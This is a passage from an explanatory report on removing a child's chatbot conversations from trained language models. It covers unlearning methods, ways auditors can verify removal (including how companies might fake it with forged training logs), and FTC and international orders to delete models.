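Some of the Llama 2 results show the opposite. Gradient ascent overshot so far that the removed emails stood out more than they would have without any unlearning, and the rare emails stood out slightly less than the random ones. Retraining the last layers worked well on GPT-2 but hardly at all on Llama 2. Wei and colleagues found that Langevin unlearning gave the best balance between privacy and general ability. But their version also added noise during the original training, so a company that trained its chatbot in the usual way couldn't expect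 the same result.

In this study, a "minority" is any group of records with a rare value, such as an area code. Children may hold a tenth of a chatbot's accounts, and many of their questions are very common, so the study does not show that children's data is 20% harder to remove. The experiments also treated each email as a separate record, so they don't measure the removal of everything one person wrote. They do suggest that the girl's message about her school and her epilepsy drug will be harder to remove than her fraction problems. A company should therefore test its method on its most unusual chats as well as on a random sample, which would consist mostly of ordinary questions.

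### A temporary measure

The best argument for approximate unlearning is that it can start within days. If the next retrained model is six months away, the company can block answers about the girl immediately, weaken the memorised passages with NPO and a retain set, and check that the chatbot still works. Even imperfect measures can reduce the chance that a classmate learns about her illness in the meantime. Hutson and colleagues would similarly use exact removal for legally significant requests and lighter methods, such as filters, for everyday protection.

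The main objection to cheap unlearning is that it also makes unlawful collection cheaper. A company could train on children's chats, benefit from them for a year, and then run an unlearning program that costs 80 cents per child. If the benefit is already "baked into the algorithm", as Hutson and colleagues put it, the company keeps most of what it gained and has little reason to check ages before training next time. It might also call the result deletion, and few parents could tell the difference.

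This objection is strongest if unlearning replaces retraining. Unlearning seems reasonable as a temporary measure, provided the company names a date for the retrained model and tells parents that the current one may still contain traces of the chats. It is less necessary if the company can simply repeat post-training. Even perfect removal would not undo the company's use of the chats for a year, so the cost of unlearning shouldn't be the company's only penalty.

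## Verifying that the data has been removed

Whether the company retrains its chatbot or alters the existing weights, the girl's mother has only the company's word that her daughter's chats are gone. She can ask the chatbot about her daughter, but if it reveals nothing, it may just have learned to refuse. The company can check far more, but it has a reason to report success. A convincing check therefore usually needs an independent auditor, such as a regulator, with the right to inspect the company's systems.

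| Party | What they can see | What they can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| The girl and her mother | The chatbot's answers, the chats in the account, and any copies they saved | Whether the chatbot repeats something private |
| The company | The training data, logs, checkpoints, and weights before and after the removal | Anything its records cover |
| The auditor | Whatever the law or the company gives access to | Depends on the access |

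*Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for an auditor. The lowest is the released model and the probabilities it gives to a text. The second adds the model from before the removal, and the third adds the weights and gradients of both models. In the paper's experiments, an auditor with the second level of access could identify the removed records almost perfectly by measuring how much worse the model had become at predicting each one.

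An auditor can test a model's answers, examine what happens inside it, or check how the company trained it. These checks can give conflicting results. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, cites a case in which a model passed one test of removal and failed another. The survey warns that a company could publish only the results that make it look compliant, so the auditor should choose the tests before anyone sees the results.

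### Testing the model's answers

Suppose an auditor runs a membership test on a forget set of 1,000 records, with the threshold set so that the test flags 1% of comparable records the model never trained on. The test flags 50 of the 1,000 records before the removal and 12 afterwards.

If no trace of the records were left, the test would still flag about 10 of them by chance, and it would flag 12 or more about 30% of the time. The 12 it flagged could therefore easily be chance, though the earlier 50 were far too many. The drop from 50 to 12 supports the company's claim that it removed the data.

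The test flagged 12 of the 1,000 records after the removal, but this doesn't prove that the data has been removed, because the test is weak. It flagged only 50 of the records before the removal, when all 1,000 were in the training data, and it has a 1% chance of flagging a record that has no remaining effect on the model. If 200 records still had their full effect, the test would flag about 18 on average (10 of those 200 and 8 of the other 800), and it would flag 12 or fewer about 9% of the time. Every record could also have kept a faint trace that raises its chance of being flagged from 1% to 1.2%, which would give an average of 12.

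The count of flagged records can be too low. If the test flagged none of the 1,000 records, that would suggest that the unlearning had overshot, because a count of zero would occur by chance in only about one in 23,000 audits.

The calculation also assumes that the 1% false positive rate is right for these records. Gulati and Wunder show that this kind of assumption can fail badly. They fine-tuned two small language models, with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 records, then retrained them without 200 of those records. A membership test on the retrained models should have been unable to tell the 200 records from other unused records, so its AUC should have been about 0.5. The AUC was 0.47 for both models on a collection of scientific abstracts, but on a collection of books it was 0.12 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so the test would have failed a company that had removed the data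 as promised.

The likely cause was the comparison group. The unused books came from a different population than the removed ones, so the test partly measured how the two kinds of book differ. When Gulati and Wunder compared the removed books with unused ones from the same source, the AUC for the second model rose from 0.26 to 0.52. An auditor who compares children's removed chats with adults' unused chats could make the same mistake. The proper comparison is with other children's unused chats, if the company may lawfully keep any.

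A company can also pass a membership test by damaging its model. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of gradient ascent combined with training on retained text. Four of them brought the average membership score close to chance, but they also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, at least twelvefold on the retained records. Gulati and Wunder therefore require a model to meet three conditions at once:

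- The membership test gives an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The error on the removed records moves at least half as far as it does under retraining, while the error on the retained records moves by no more than a fifth of that distance.
- Perplexity on retained and unseen text rises by no more than 10%.

The retrained model met all three on the abstracts. None of the settings tried for gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB did. The models were small and the range of settings was limited, so larger models or better settings might pass. An audit like this also needs at least a few retrained models for comparison. A company could make these on a small scale, but the auditor would then have to assume that the results carry over to the main chatbot.

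A model's error on the forget set can change even when no data has been removed. Gulati and Wunder gave a model a routine update on 200 new records, removing nothing, and its error on the forget set moved 13% as far as it would have under retraining. An auditor who saw only that the model had become slightly worse at predicting the girl's chats might mistake a routine update for a partial removal.

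A company can produce its own evidence by comparing its model before and after the removal. For each text, it takes the log-probability of each token under the old model, subtracts the log-probability under the new one, and averages the differences. If the old model gave each token of the girl's message a probability of 0.5 and the new one gives it 0.05, the gap is ln 10, or about 2.3. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) call a removal auditable if this gap separates the texts that were supposed to be removed from the retained ones. They scored eleven unlearning methods on auditability, forgetting, preserved abilities and resistance to outsiders who try to detect the removal, and none did well on all four.

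The gap is weak evidence when the company presents it. It shows that the model's behavior on the girl's texts has changed, but not that the model now resembles one that never saw them. Tiwary and colleagues also found that further training could widen the gap directly, so a company could report a large gap without removing anything more. More generally, *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) found that a dishonest company can falsely pass checks that rely only on a model's outputs.

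### Looking inside the model

For this reason, Zhou and colleagues compare the internal representations (activations) of the original and the unlearned model. They use four measures for each removed example:

- whether different units in the network become active
- how far the representation moves
- whether its nearest neighbours among other examples change
- whether it still fits in with similar examples

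The verifier takes the same measurements on retained examples, because any update moves representations to some extent. The verifier then shuffles the labels "removed" and "retained" many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces, and accepts the removal only if at least two of the four measures give strong evidence of it.

Its average accuracy was 98.9% when the request covered a whole class, such as every picture of one person, and 94.9% when it covered individual examples. Without the matched retained examples, accuracy on individual examples fell from 95.7% to 77.4% in one test. The main experiments used three image classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50) on two collections of everyday objects and one of faces. On seven other image networks, accuracy on individual examples ranged from 91.1% to 96.0%.

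These results don't yet help much with a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues leave models that generate text or images to future work. Their requests to remove individual examples covered 10% of the training data, while the girl's chats are a minute fraction of a chatbot's training data. The verifier also accepted the result 64.7% of the time when the researchers carried out only three-quarters of such a request.

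"Accuracy" here means recognising whether someone ran an unlearning procedure. The verifier counts as correct if it accepts a model treated with SCRUB, one of the methods that failed Gulati and Wunder's audit of language models. So even with a correct verdict, the mother would know only that the company had done something substantial to the model, not how much her daughter's data still influenced it. The auditor also has to trust that the system displaying the representations is running the model the company submitted.

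### Why weights alone cannot show what a model was trained on

Better tests would not fully solve the problem, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A training program normally processes examples in batches and changes the weights according to the average of their gradients. Suppose a model has a single weight, and a batch contains the girl's chat, with a gradient of 2, and another chat, with a gradient of 4, for an average of 3. A batch of two other people's chats, with gradients of 1 and 5, also averages 3 and changes the weight by the same amount, so nobody can tell from the new weight which batch the program used.

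With millions of weights, an exact match is much harder to find, but a close one may be enough. Thudi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to replace batches that contained a particular image. They drew many random batches without that image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed by about 10⁻⁶. Larger batches made this easier, because large random batches tend to have similar averages.

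A company could exploit this without changing its model. It would take its real training log and replace each batch that contained one of the girl's chats with one that had nearly the same effect. The edited log would then seem to show that the company had produced the same weights without her data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor a series of checkpoints can prove that the data was removed. A company can only show that it followed a procedure that removes the data, and someone else has to be able to check that it did.

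This kind of forgery is harder in practice. An auditor can load a checkpoint, run the next step on the batch in the log, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal even in an honest run, but Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger. They also describe an earlier argument that an auditor should accept no error at all. That is possible only with the original hardware and software, which may no longer be available.

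An auditor who has the logs and checkpoints can probably catch today's forgeries, but one who has only the final weights can't check for them. It is much easier to show that a removal failed than that it succeeded. If the chatbot writes out the girl's message about her school and her epilepsy drug, it almost certainly learned the message from her chats or a copy of them.

### What the law can require

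This affects how a law or an order should define removal. If either required weights that show no influence of the girl's data, the same weights could satisfy or violate the requirement, depending on how they were trained. Gulati and Wunder also note that Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't say how to test a trained model for traces of erased data.

A workable definition would describe a procedure. It could require the company to start from a checkpoint that predates the girl's chats, train on a listed dataset that excludes them and everything derived from them, and keep records of the run. An auditor can check each step. For approximate unlearning, the definition would also have to specify the method, its settings and the tests the model must pass, since the term "unlearned" could describe almost anything.

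The law can still set requirements for the model itself if they concern what people can get out of it. The EDPB's test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to extract personal data from the model as it is now, regardless of its history. An auditor can check this by attacking the model, although a better attack might succeed where the auditor's failed. The girl's mother may want assurance both that nobody can learn about the epilepsy from the chatbot and that the company has stopped benefiting from the chats.

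### Marks planted before training

Users can make their data easier to detect by marking it before a company trains on it. In the simplest version, a user adds some artificial examples that pair an odd trigger with an odd response. If the model gives that response to the trigger, it was trained on the user's data. If it stops doing so after a deletion request, this suggests the company complied.

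The weakness is that this tests only the artificial examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, point out that approximate unlearning can remove such examples much faster than a user's real data. The trigger may stop working while the model still remembers the rest. Their own method, self-supervised model seeding, therefore puts the mark inside the real data:

1. The user creates a secret seed, such as a unique number, and embeds it in each example without changing the example's label.
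2. The company trains the model on its normal task and, at the same time, on a second task that makes it learn the whole example, including the seed.
3. The user trains a small verifier that recognises traces of the seed in the model's outputs.
4. After asking for removal, the user queries the model again and checks whether the traces are gone.

The user doesn't need access to the weights, and the method worked with both exact and approximate unlearning. A larger seed is easier to detect but also easier for the company to notice. The company must cooperate during training by adding the second task. The researchers assume the company trains honestly and might cheat only when asked to unlearn.

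None of this helps the girl, because she had no reason to mark her chats when she asked about fractions. Adding a mark now would not change the model already trained on her chats. Even if she had added one at the time, the clean-up before training might have removed it.

Marks could be more useful to a regulator that wants to test a company in advance. The regulator could open test accounts, write marked chats in them as a twelve-year-old, report the user's age before the next training run, and later check whether the new model has learned the marks. This would test whether the company excludes data from users it knows are children. The marks would probably have to appear many times to be detectable, and this repetition might make the accounts look unusual.

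### Proving how the company retrained

The auditor could check the training procedure by reading all the data and logs, but that would expose other users' chats and the company's trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the company convince the auditor that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) applies this to retraining.

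The company first publishes commitments to its dataset and its model. A commitment is a short string, similar to a hash, that hides the data but prevents the company from later passing off different data as the original. The company also commits to a table of bits, with a 1 for each record that stays and a 0 for each record it must remove. The people who supplied the data check their own part of the table and sign it.

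The company then retrains the model, multiplying each record's contribution by its bit, so that a removed record contributes nothing. If *D* is the committed dataset, *b* the table of bits and *w*₀ the starting weights, the company proves that the new weights are

*w*′ = Train(*w*₀, *D*, *b*)

without revealing *D*, *b* or *w*′. When more people ask for removal, the program combines the old and new bits so that a 0 stays a 0. For example, 1101 followed by 1011 gives 1001. The company therefore can't quietly put a removed record back. It must also select its batches with a random number generator whose results others can verify, which makes it much harder to choose batches that imitate the removed data.

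The largest model tested was a three-layer network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, so it had only a few dozen weights. For one training step on 50 examples, the company's side took 0.94 seconds to produce the proof, after 8.9 seconds of setup. The proof was 192 bytes long and took 0.2 seconds to check. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 10,000 steps would take about two and a half hours even for this tiny network.

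Proving a chatbot's complete training is still far from feasible. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image network. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Adapters may be the best place to start, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), because the proof has to cover changes to only a few weights.

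Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving something narrower. The company commits to its finished weights before the auditor reveals a set of texts. It then proves, without revealing the weights, how well the committed model predicts those texts. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 512-token sequence, or about five hours for the girl's 140 conversations if each filled one sequence. The proof would guarantee that the scores in a membership test came from the committed model, but those scores would be no better at detecting a faint trace of the data than scores the auditor measured directly.

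A proof can also cover a single approximate unlearning step. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer whose customers have adapted its model on their own devices. The developer specifies which weights to remove, and each device generates a proof that it removed them and made the prescribed adjustments to the other weights. For an image model, the proof took about two hours to generate and was about 400 megabytes. This could help a chatbot company whose business customers have fine-tuned copies that still carry the influence of children's chats. But the proof shows only that the customer ran the agreed procedure, and it would be valid even if that procedure left traces of the chats in the model.

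### What a valid proof can miss

A proof of retraining covers only the data the company has committed to and marked. In the earlier example, the company believed that ten of the girl's conversations had never entered a dataset. Suppose those ten are in dataset 7, without her account code. The company sets the bits to 0 for the 140 conversations it found there and leaves the bits for the other ten at 1. It then retrains and produces a valid proof, even though the new model has still trained on ten of her conversations.

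The company could also hide data in the starting weights. The proof begins with *w*₀ and doesn't cover how *w*₀ was produced. If the company had already trained that checkpoint on a file of chats that it never committed to, those chats would influence the new model, and the proof would still be valid. The auditor would need evidence for every earlier stage of training, back to random weights.

Even when the proof is valid, retraining also leaves copies of the girl's story in other people's chats. Wang and colleagues suggest a proof that flags retained records whose gradients closely resemble those of the removed ones. But they leave open what the company should do next, since removing another person's record could violate that person's rights.

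These gaps remain because a mathematical proof can't establish whether the company's records match what really happened. A company that overlooks a child's account can produce the same valid proof as one that has found every account.

### What an auditor would need

The auditor needs the company to have committed to the data before training on it. If the company committed only after the mother's letter, it could leave out anything it wanted to hide. For each training run, the company should commit to the exact dataset, the provenance records that link its rows to accounts, and the starting weights. The auditor can then compare a sample of the rows with the original accounts and look for chats whose codes are missing.

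The training logs must include enough detail, such as the software version, for the auditor to replay the run. The auditor also needs checkpoints from the run to test whether the logs are accurate. The company does not have to save the weights after every step. If it saved them every 1,000 steps, the auditor could pick a few of the intervals between checkpoints at random and repeat the training in each. At the storage price used earlier, 100 checkpoints of a model with 100 billion weights would cost less than $500 a month.

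If the company used chats only in post-training, the auditor might be able to repeat that whole stage, which costs far less than repeating pre-training. Few parents could pay to repeat either stage. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator users trust could check on their behalf.

To test the model itself, the auditor needs the girl's chats and the weights from before and after the removal. Hashes are enough to find copies of a chat in a dataset, but a membership test requires the text. The company would therefore have to give the auditor a sealed copy of the chats before deleting its own, with a fixed date for destroying the auditor's copy.

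Finally, the auditor has to make sure that the company is using the model that passed. It can hash the approved weights and, at unannounced times, compare the result with a hash of the weights on the company's servers. It can do the same for the phone model and any compressed versions.

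## Regulators' orders to delete models

A regulator can order a company to destroy a chatbot even if no test can show how much of the girl's chats remains in it. In the United States, the FTC has issued or negotiated such model deletion orders, which lawyers also call algorithmic disgorgement, since 2019. Most of the companies agreed to the orders in settlements, and the models were much smaller than a modern chatbot.

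### How an order works

The Everalbum case shows the procedure most clearly. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. In 2017 the company added a feature that recognised people in users' photos and was on by default, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021). The FTC (2021) charged Everalbum with misleading users about when it applied face recognition and with falsely promising to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts.

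FTC staff drafted a complaint and negotiated a settlement with Everalbum, which neither admitted nor denied the charges and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. The FTC published the agreement for 30 days of public comment and made it final in May 2021, without needing a judge's approval.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* uses the term "affected work product" for any model or algorithm that Everalbum developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. Everalbum had to delete:

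- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, the face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) of users who had not expressly agreed to them
- within 90 days, all affected work product

After each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that a court, an agency or another legal duty required it to keep, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. It then had to delete the material within 30 days after the duty ended.

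The order required Everalbum to send the FTC a sworn compliance report a year later. It runs for at least 20 years and binds any company that takes over the business. During that time, the FTC can demand records, interview staff, pose as a customer and seek fines for violations of the order. The FTC could not fine Everalbum for the original conduct because the general consumer protection law it relied on does not allow fines for a first offence.

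The order does not require an independent check of the deletion. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to publish the compliance report, and the FTC agreed. In the redacted version, Paravision, as the company is now called, covers the deletion in one sentence, saying it submitted the required statements on time. The report does not list the models the company destroyed or explain how it found them. Paravision also states in the report that the technology it sells was not trained on Ever's data. The company had already said that it deleted the data and algorithms before the order became final, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

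In children's privacy cases, the FTC instead refers the matter to the Department of Justice, which usually files a complaint and an agreed order together in federal court. A judge has to approve the order, and COPPA allows fines for a first offence.

### What counts as affected work product

The definition's wording determines how many derivatives of the girl's chats an order would reach. The order against Everalbum covers models and algorithms. The FTC's *Final Order* against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, from two years earlier, is broader. It covers any information or work product that "originated, in whole or in part," from the data, including algorithms and equations. The table applies both definitions to the derivatives traced earlier, with children's chats in place of the original kinds of data. No court has interpreted either definition in a case like this.

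| Derivative of the girl's chats | "Models or algorithms developed using" the data | "Information or work product" that originated from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained on the chats | Covered | Covered |
| Reward model trained on reviewers' comparisons | Probably covered | Covered |
| 50 synthetic conversations | Not covered, since they are text | Covered |
| Second chatbot, trained with the reward model | Unclear | Probably covered |
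| Phone model distilled from the first chatbot | Unclear | Probably covered |

The U.S. Department of Justice's later *Amazon Proposed Stipulated Order* has a third version, which defines a "data product" to include inferences from the data and any service that the data has "improved or enhanced". That would probably cover the phone model too.

None of these definitions sets a minimum amount of data. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a company must delete a model even if it lawfully collected most of the training data. The girl's 140 conversations would make up about seven billionths of a 10-trillion-token training set, but the Everalbum wording, read literally, would still require the company to destroy the chatbot.

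An order to delete a model may not cover copies that others hold. The order against Everalbum does not require it to recall models from its business customers. Cambridge Analytica had to give the FTC the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from it. For a chatbot that customers have fine-tuned, the regulator would need at least such a list.

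### The cases from 2019 to 2023

The table compares six cases. Only Everalbum's compliance report appears to be public.

| Case | Data | Were children involved? | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Facebook profiles | Not an issue in the case | The data and everything derived from it, including algorithms |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and faces | Not an issue in the case | Photos, face embeddings and models |
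| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Children's weight, food and exercise | Yes | Data without parental consent, and models |
| Amazon Alexa (2023) | Voice recordings and locations | Yes | Inactive child profiles and certain recordings and locations |
| Edmodo (2023) | Pupils' personal data | Yes | Data without valid consent, and models |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Shoppers' faces | Some shoppers were children | Photos and the algorithms developed from them |

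Cambridge Analytica obtained its data through a Facebook app. About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, but it also gave the firm information about another 50 to 65 million, according to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019). The firm was bankrupt and did not oppose the FTC's request for a ruling, so the FTC issued the order without a settlement. The firm had to destroy everything within ten days of the order's effective date, or within ten days of getting back any data that British investigators were holding. The order also bars it from benefiting from the data.

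The app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, and the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, did settle. They also had to destroy any algorithms or equations derived from the data, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*. The Washington Legal Foundation described Everalbum's settlement as apparently the first to require the deletion of intellectual property, but Kogan's and Nix's settlements seem to have come earlier.

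The Kurbo case is closest to the girl's. Kurbo, which belonged to WW (formerly Weight Watchers), offered a weight-loss app for children from the age of eight. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) reports more than 279,500 users by February 2020, at least 18,600 of them recorded as under 13. The sign-up screen let children register without a parent if they said they were at least 13. Hundreds of them later corrected their birth dates to show that they were younger, so Kurbo knew their first answer was false, but it let them keep using the app and continued to collect their data. Until August 2021, it kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked for its deletion.

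Under the settlement, the companies had to destroy the children's data unless they obtained parental consent within 30 days. They had 90 days to destroy any models developed with that data and send a sworn statement, according to Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that they also had to tell the FTC how many accounts they had notified, and could not benefit from the data collected before the order. The court approved the order on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC.

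It was the first COPPA order to require the deletion of models, but the complaint does not allege that the companies had trained one. It mentions that the app used children's ages to calculate their body mass index, which requires only a fixed formula. The Justice Department also did not ask the court in its complaint to have any model destroyed. That requirement appeared only in the settlement, and the companies may have had no models to delete.

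In the Alexa case, Amazon's voice assistant did learn from children. Their recordings were valuable for training it because children speak differently from adults, according to the FTC's guidance on the case. The FTC said Amazon kept the recordings indefinitely and ignored parents' requests to delete them. Amazon paid a $25 million fine. It had six months to set up a process for identifying inactive child profiles, and had to delete the children's data in them within 90 days, according to the law firm Willkie (2023). The order also prohibited Amazon from training its algorithms on such data, but the FTC's announcement did not mention destroying models Amazon had already trained. In a settlement announced the same day, Amazon's subsidiary Ring had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos its staff had unlawfully viewed.

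Edmodo, an online platform for schools, collected pupils' data without valid parental consent and used it for advertising. It had to delete any models developed with data for which it had neither a parent's consent nor a school's authorisation. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff once searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and the algorithms developed from them, tell other companies to do the same, and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

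Most of these orders affected products the companies had already discontinued. Everalbum had closed its app, Edmodo had stopped operating in the United States, and Rite Aid had switched off its face recognition in 2020. The cases therefore show that companies will agree to delete models, but they give little evidence of what would happen if a regulator ordered a company to destroy its main product.

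### Orders since 2025

In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring the location-data broker Gravy Analytics to delete historic location data and products developed from it. The agency's best-known children's privacy settlements later that year were narrower.

Apitor makes robot toys that children control with an app. According to the complaint, it collected children's locations and disclosed them without parental consent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) gives Apitor 60 days to delete the personal information of everyone who used its Android app, unless it has notified the parents and obtained their consent. The company therefore doesn't have to work out which users were children. It must also report how many parents agreed, refused or did not answer. The order imposes a $500,000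 fine, which is suspended as long as the company's account of its finances proves accurate.

The Apitor order's definitions and deletion clause do not mention models or algorithms. Apitor may not have had any, but the government included them in the Kurbo order without alleging that Kurbo had any. The Apitor order also defines deletion as removing information so that nobody can retrieve it "in the normal course of business". If a court applied this definition to a chatbot, the company could argue that it had deleted the girl's chats because only an expert attacker could extract them.

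Disney agreed in September 2025 to pay $10 million because it had failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children, which let YouTube collect data from children who watched them and use it for targeted advertising. Disney also has to review how it labels its videos. The settlement does not appear to require anyone to delete a model, and the main users of the data were YouTube and its advertisers.

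Two settlements are too few to show that the FTC has abandoned model deletion, but a company that negotiates with the agency today probably has a better chance of keeping its model than WW had in 2022. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, although that order did not involve model deletion.

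### Enforcement outside the United States

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing an adequate legal basis and for not checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign, but did not order it to delete or retrain a model. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the decision in March 2026.

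The Garante also blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, and in 2025 it fined the chatbot's maker, Luka, €5 million. The regulator found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using personal data and no effective age check. It then opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model, and does not appear to have announced a result.

In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has relied on negotiation. In October 2026 it announced that ten developers had changed their data protection practices or promised to do so, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The examples given are of better documentation. Anthropic now explains why it uses the personal data of people who are not its customers at each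 stage of model development, and Apple will describe the purposes of its training data and the filters it uses to exclude some of it. Neither change removes anything from a trained model. The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices are technically difficult to reconcile with British data protection law, and said it was raising this with the government. X and xAI are not on the list because the ICO was already investigating them.

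In 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab, which had trained the chatbot Lee Luda on private messages from about 600,000 people. The company had also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without parental consent. Before the fine, it had promised to destroy the chatbot's conversation model. In January 2025 the same regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model built with data from Kakao Pay users.

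No authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a large general-purpose model. The EDPB says European authorities can order a model deleted if this is proportionate. However, the two best-known Italian cases ended in fines.

### The case for destroying the model

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who was acting chair of the FTC when it finalised the Everalbum order, argued that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm developed with it. In her view, deleting only the data lets the company keep what it wanted the data for. Her fellow commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum settlement a "course correction", according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*. In 2019 Google and YouTube had paid $170 million over their use of children's data for targeted advertising, but kept the technology they had developed with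 it. According to The Quint's *Death to Algorithms*, Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, described the Kurbo order as a demand to delete "ill-gotten data" and destroy algorithms derived from it.

The argument for deterrence is mainly about money. Suppose a company saves $1 million by training on children's chats instead of buying other data, and there is a 10% chance that a regulator finds out. If the regulator takes back only the $1 million, the company still gains $900,000 on average. Getting caught has to cost more than $10 million to make the practice unprofitable. Losing a model that costs $11.4 million to retrain would be enough. WW's fine was $1.5 million, or about $81 for each of the 18,600 children, although the law allowed up to $43,792 per violation.

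Deleting a model also avoids most of the problems with verifying unlearning, because nobody has to measure the traces of a chat left in its weights. The regulator still has to establish that the company found every affected model and didn't use a deleted model to train its replacement.

### Objections to the remedy

According to Hutson and colleagues, the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that ordering a company to delete a model can be grossly disproportionate. The company might lose a model that cost millions because of a tiny part of its training data. He wants courts to consider how blameworthy the company was, how much the data contributed to the model, and whether a milder remedy would work. Under this approach, as under Europe's proportionality test, the company could probably keep its model if it had trained on one girl's chats, but not necessarily if it had trained on those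 of 300,000 children.

The words "in whole or in part" make this distinction harder to draw because they cover one chat as well as a million. A threshold based on share of the training data would be easy to apply, but it would favour the largest companies, because a million children's chats might exceed 1% of a small developer's data and fall far below 1% of OpenAI's. A small amount of post-training data can also have a large effect on a chatbot's behaviour, even if it falls below the threshold. A better test might combine the number of children affected with the stage of training at which the company used their chats.

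The cost to the company also depends little on how serious the violation was. If a chatbot earns $1 billion a month and goes offline for the 17 days of computing needed to retrain it, the company loses about $570 million, or 57 times the amount needed for deterrence in the example above. If the company was about to replace the chatbot anyway, it loses almost nothing. Everalbum said it had deleted its algorithms before the order became final, so the order probably cost it little.

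Destroying a chatbot would also affect people who did nothing wrong, including adults who rely on it and businesses that built software on it. They would not necessarily lose it immediately, because the Everalbum and Kurbo orders allowed 90 days for deletion. That could be enough time to train a replacement if the company had good records and spare chips, though testing it and moving customers to it could take longer. Destruction can also eliminate evidence that other parents need for their own lawsuits, so the exception for material that a company is legally required to keep is important.

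It is also uncertain whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to destroy a model. Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself and the other companies settled, so no court has decided the question after hearing both sides. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a provision the FTC had long used to recover money from companies allows only injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. A company could argue that destroying its model amounts to taking away its profits. The FTC could answer with the mother's argument that running the model uses the data, so deleting the model simply stops the violation. That answer is convincing if the model can reproduce the chats, but the company has a stronger case if the model has only become slightly better at talking to children.

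### Remedies short of destruction

A regulator could let the company keep running the old model until a fixed date while it retrains without the children's data. This seems the best remedy in most large cases, because it produces a model that never trained on the listed chats and interrupts the service less than immediate deletion would. The order should specify the retraining procedure, so that an auditor can check it, and set a daily payment for missing the deadline. A reasonable deadline might be 90 days for a full training run and 30 days for repeating post-training.

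Supervised unlearning would be cheaper. Hutson and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a company to remove a dataset's influence, retrain only some parts of the model, or filter its outputs. An order that relies on filters should state that filtering does not count as deletion and require tests for what remains of the data in the model. Since current unlearning methods often fail such tests, supervised unlearning makes more sense as a stopgap, or for a few users' chats, than as the final remedy for hundreds of thousands of users.

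The regulator could also make the company pay an amount based on the number of children, or on the revenue the model earned while it contained their data. This could deter violations without taking the chatbot away from anyone. In the earlier example, $50 for each of 300,000 children would come to $15 million, more than the cost of retraining. But if payment is the only penalty, a rich company can treat it as the price of using children's data. American civil penalties normally go to the Treasury, so the girl would receive none of the money.

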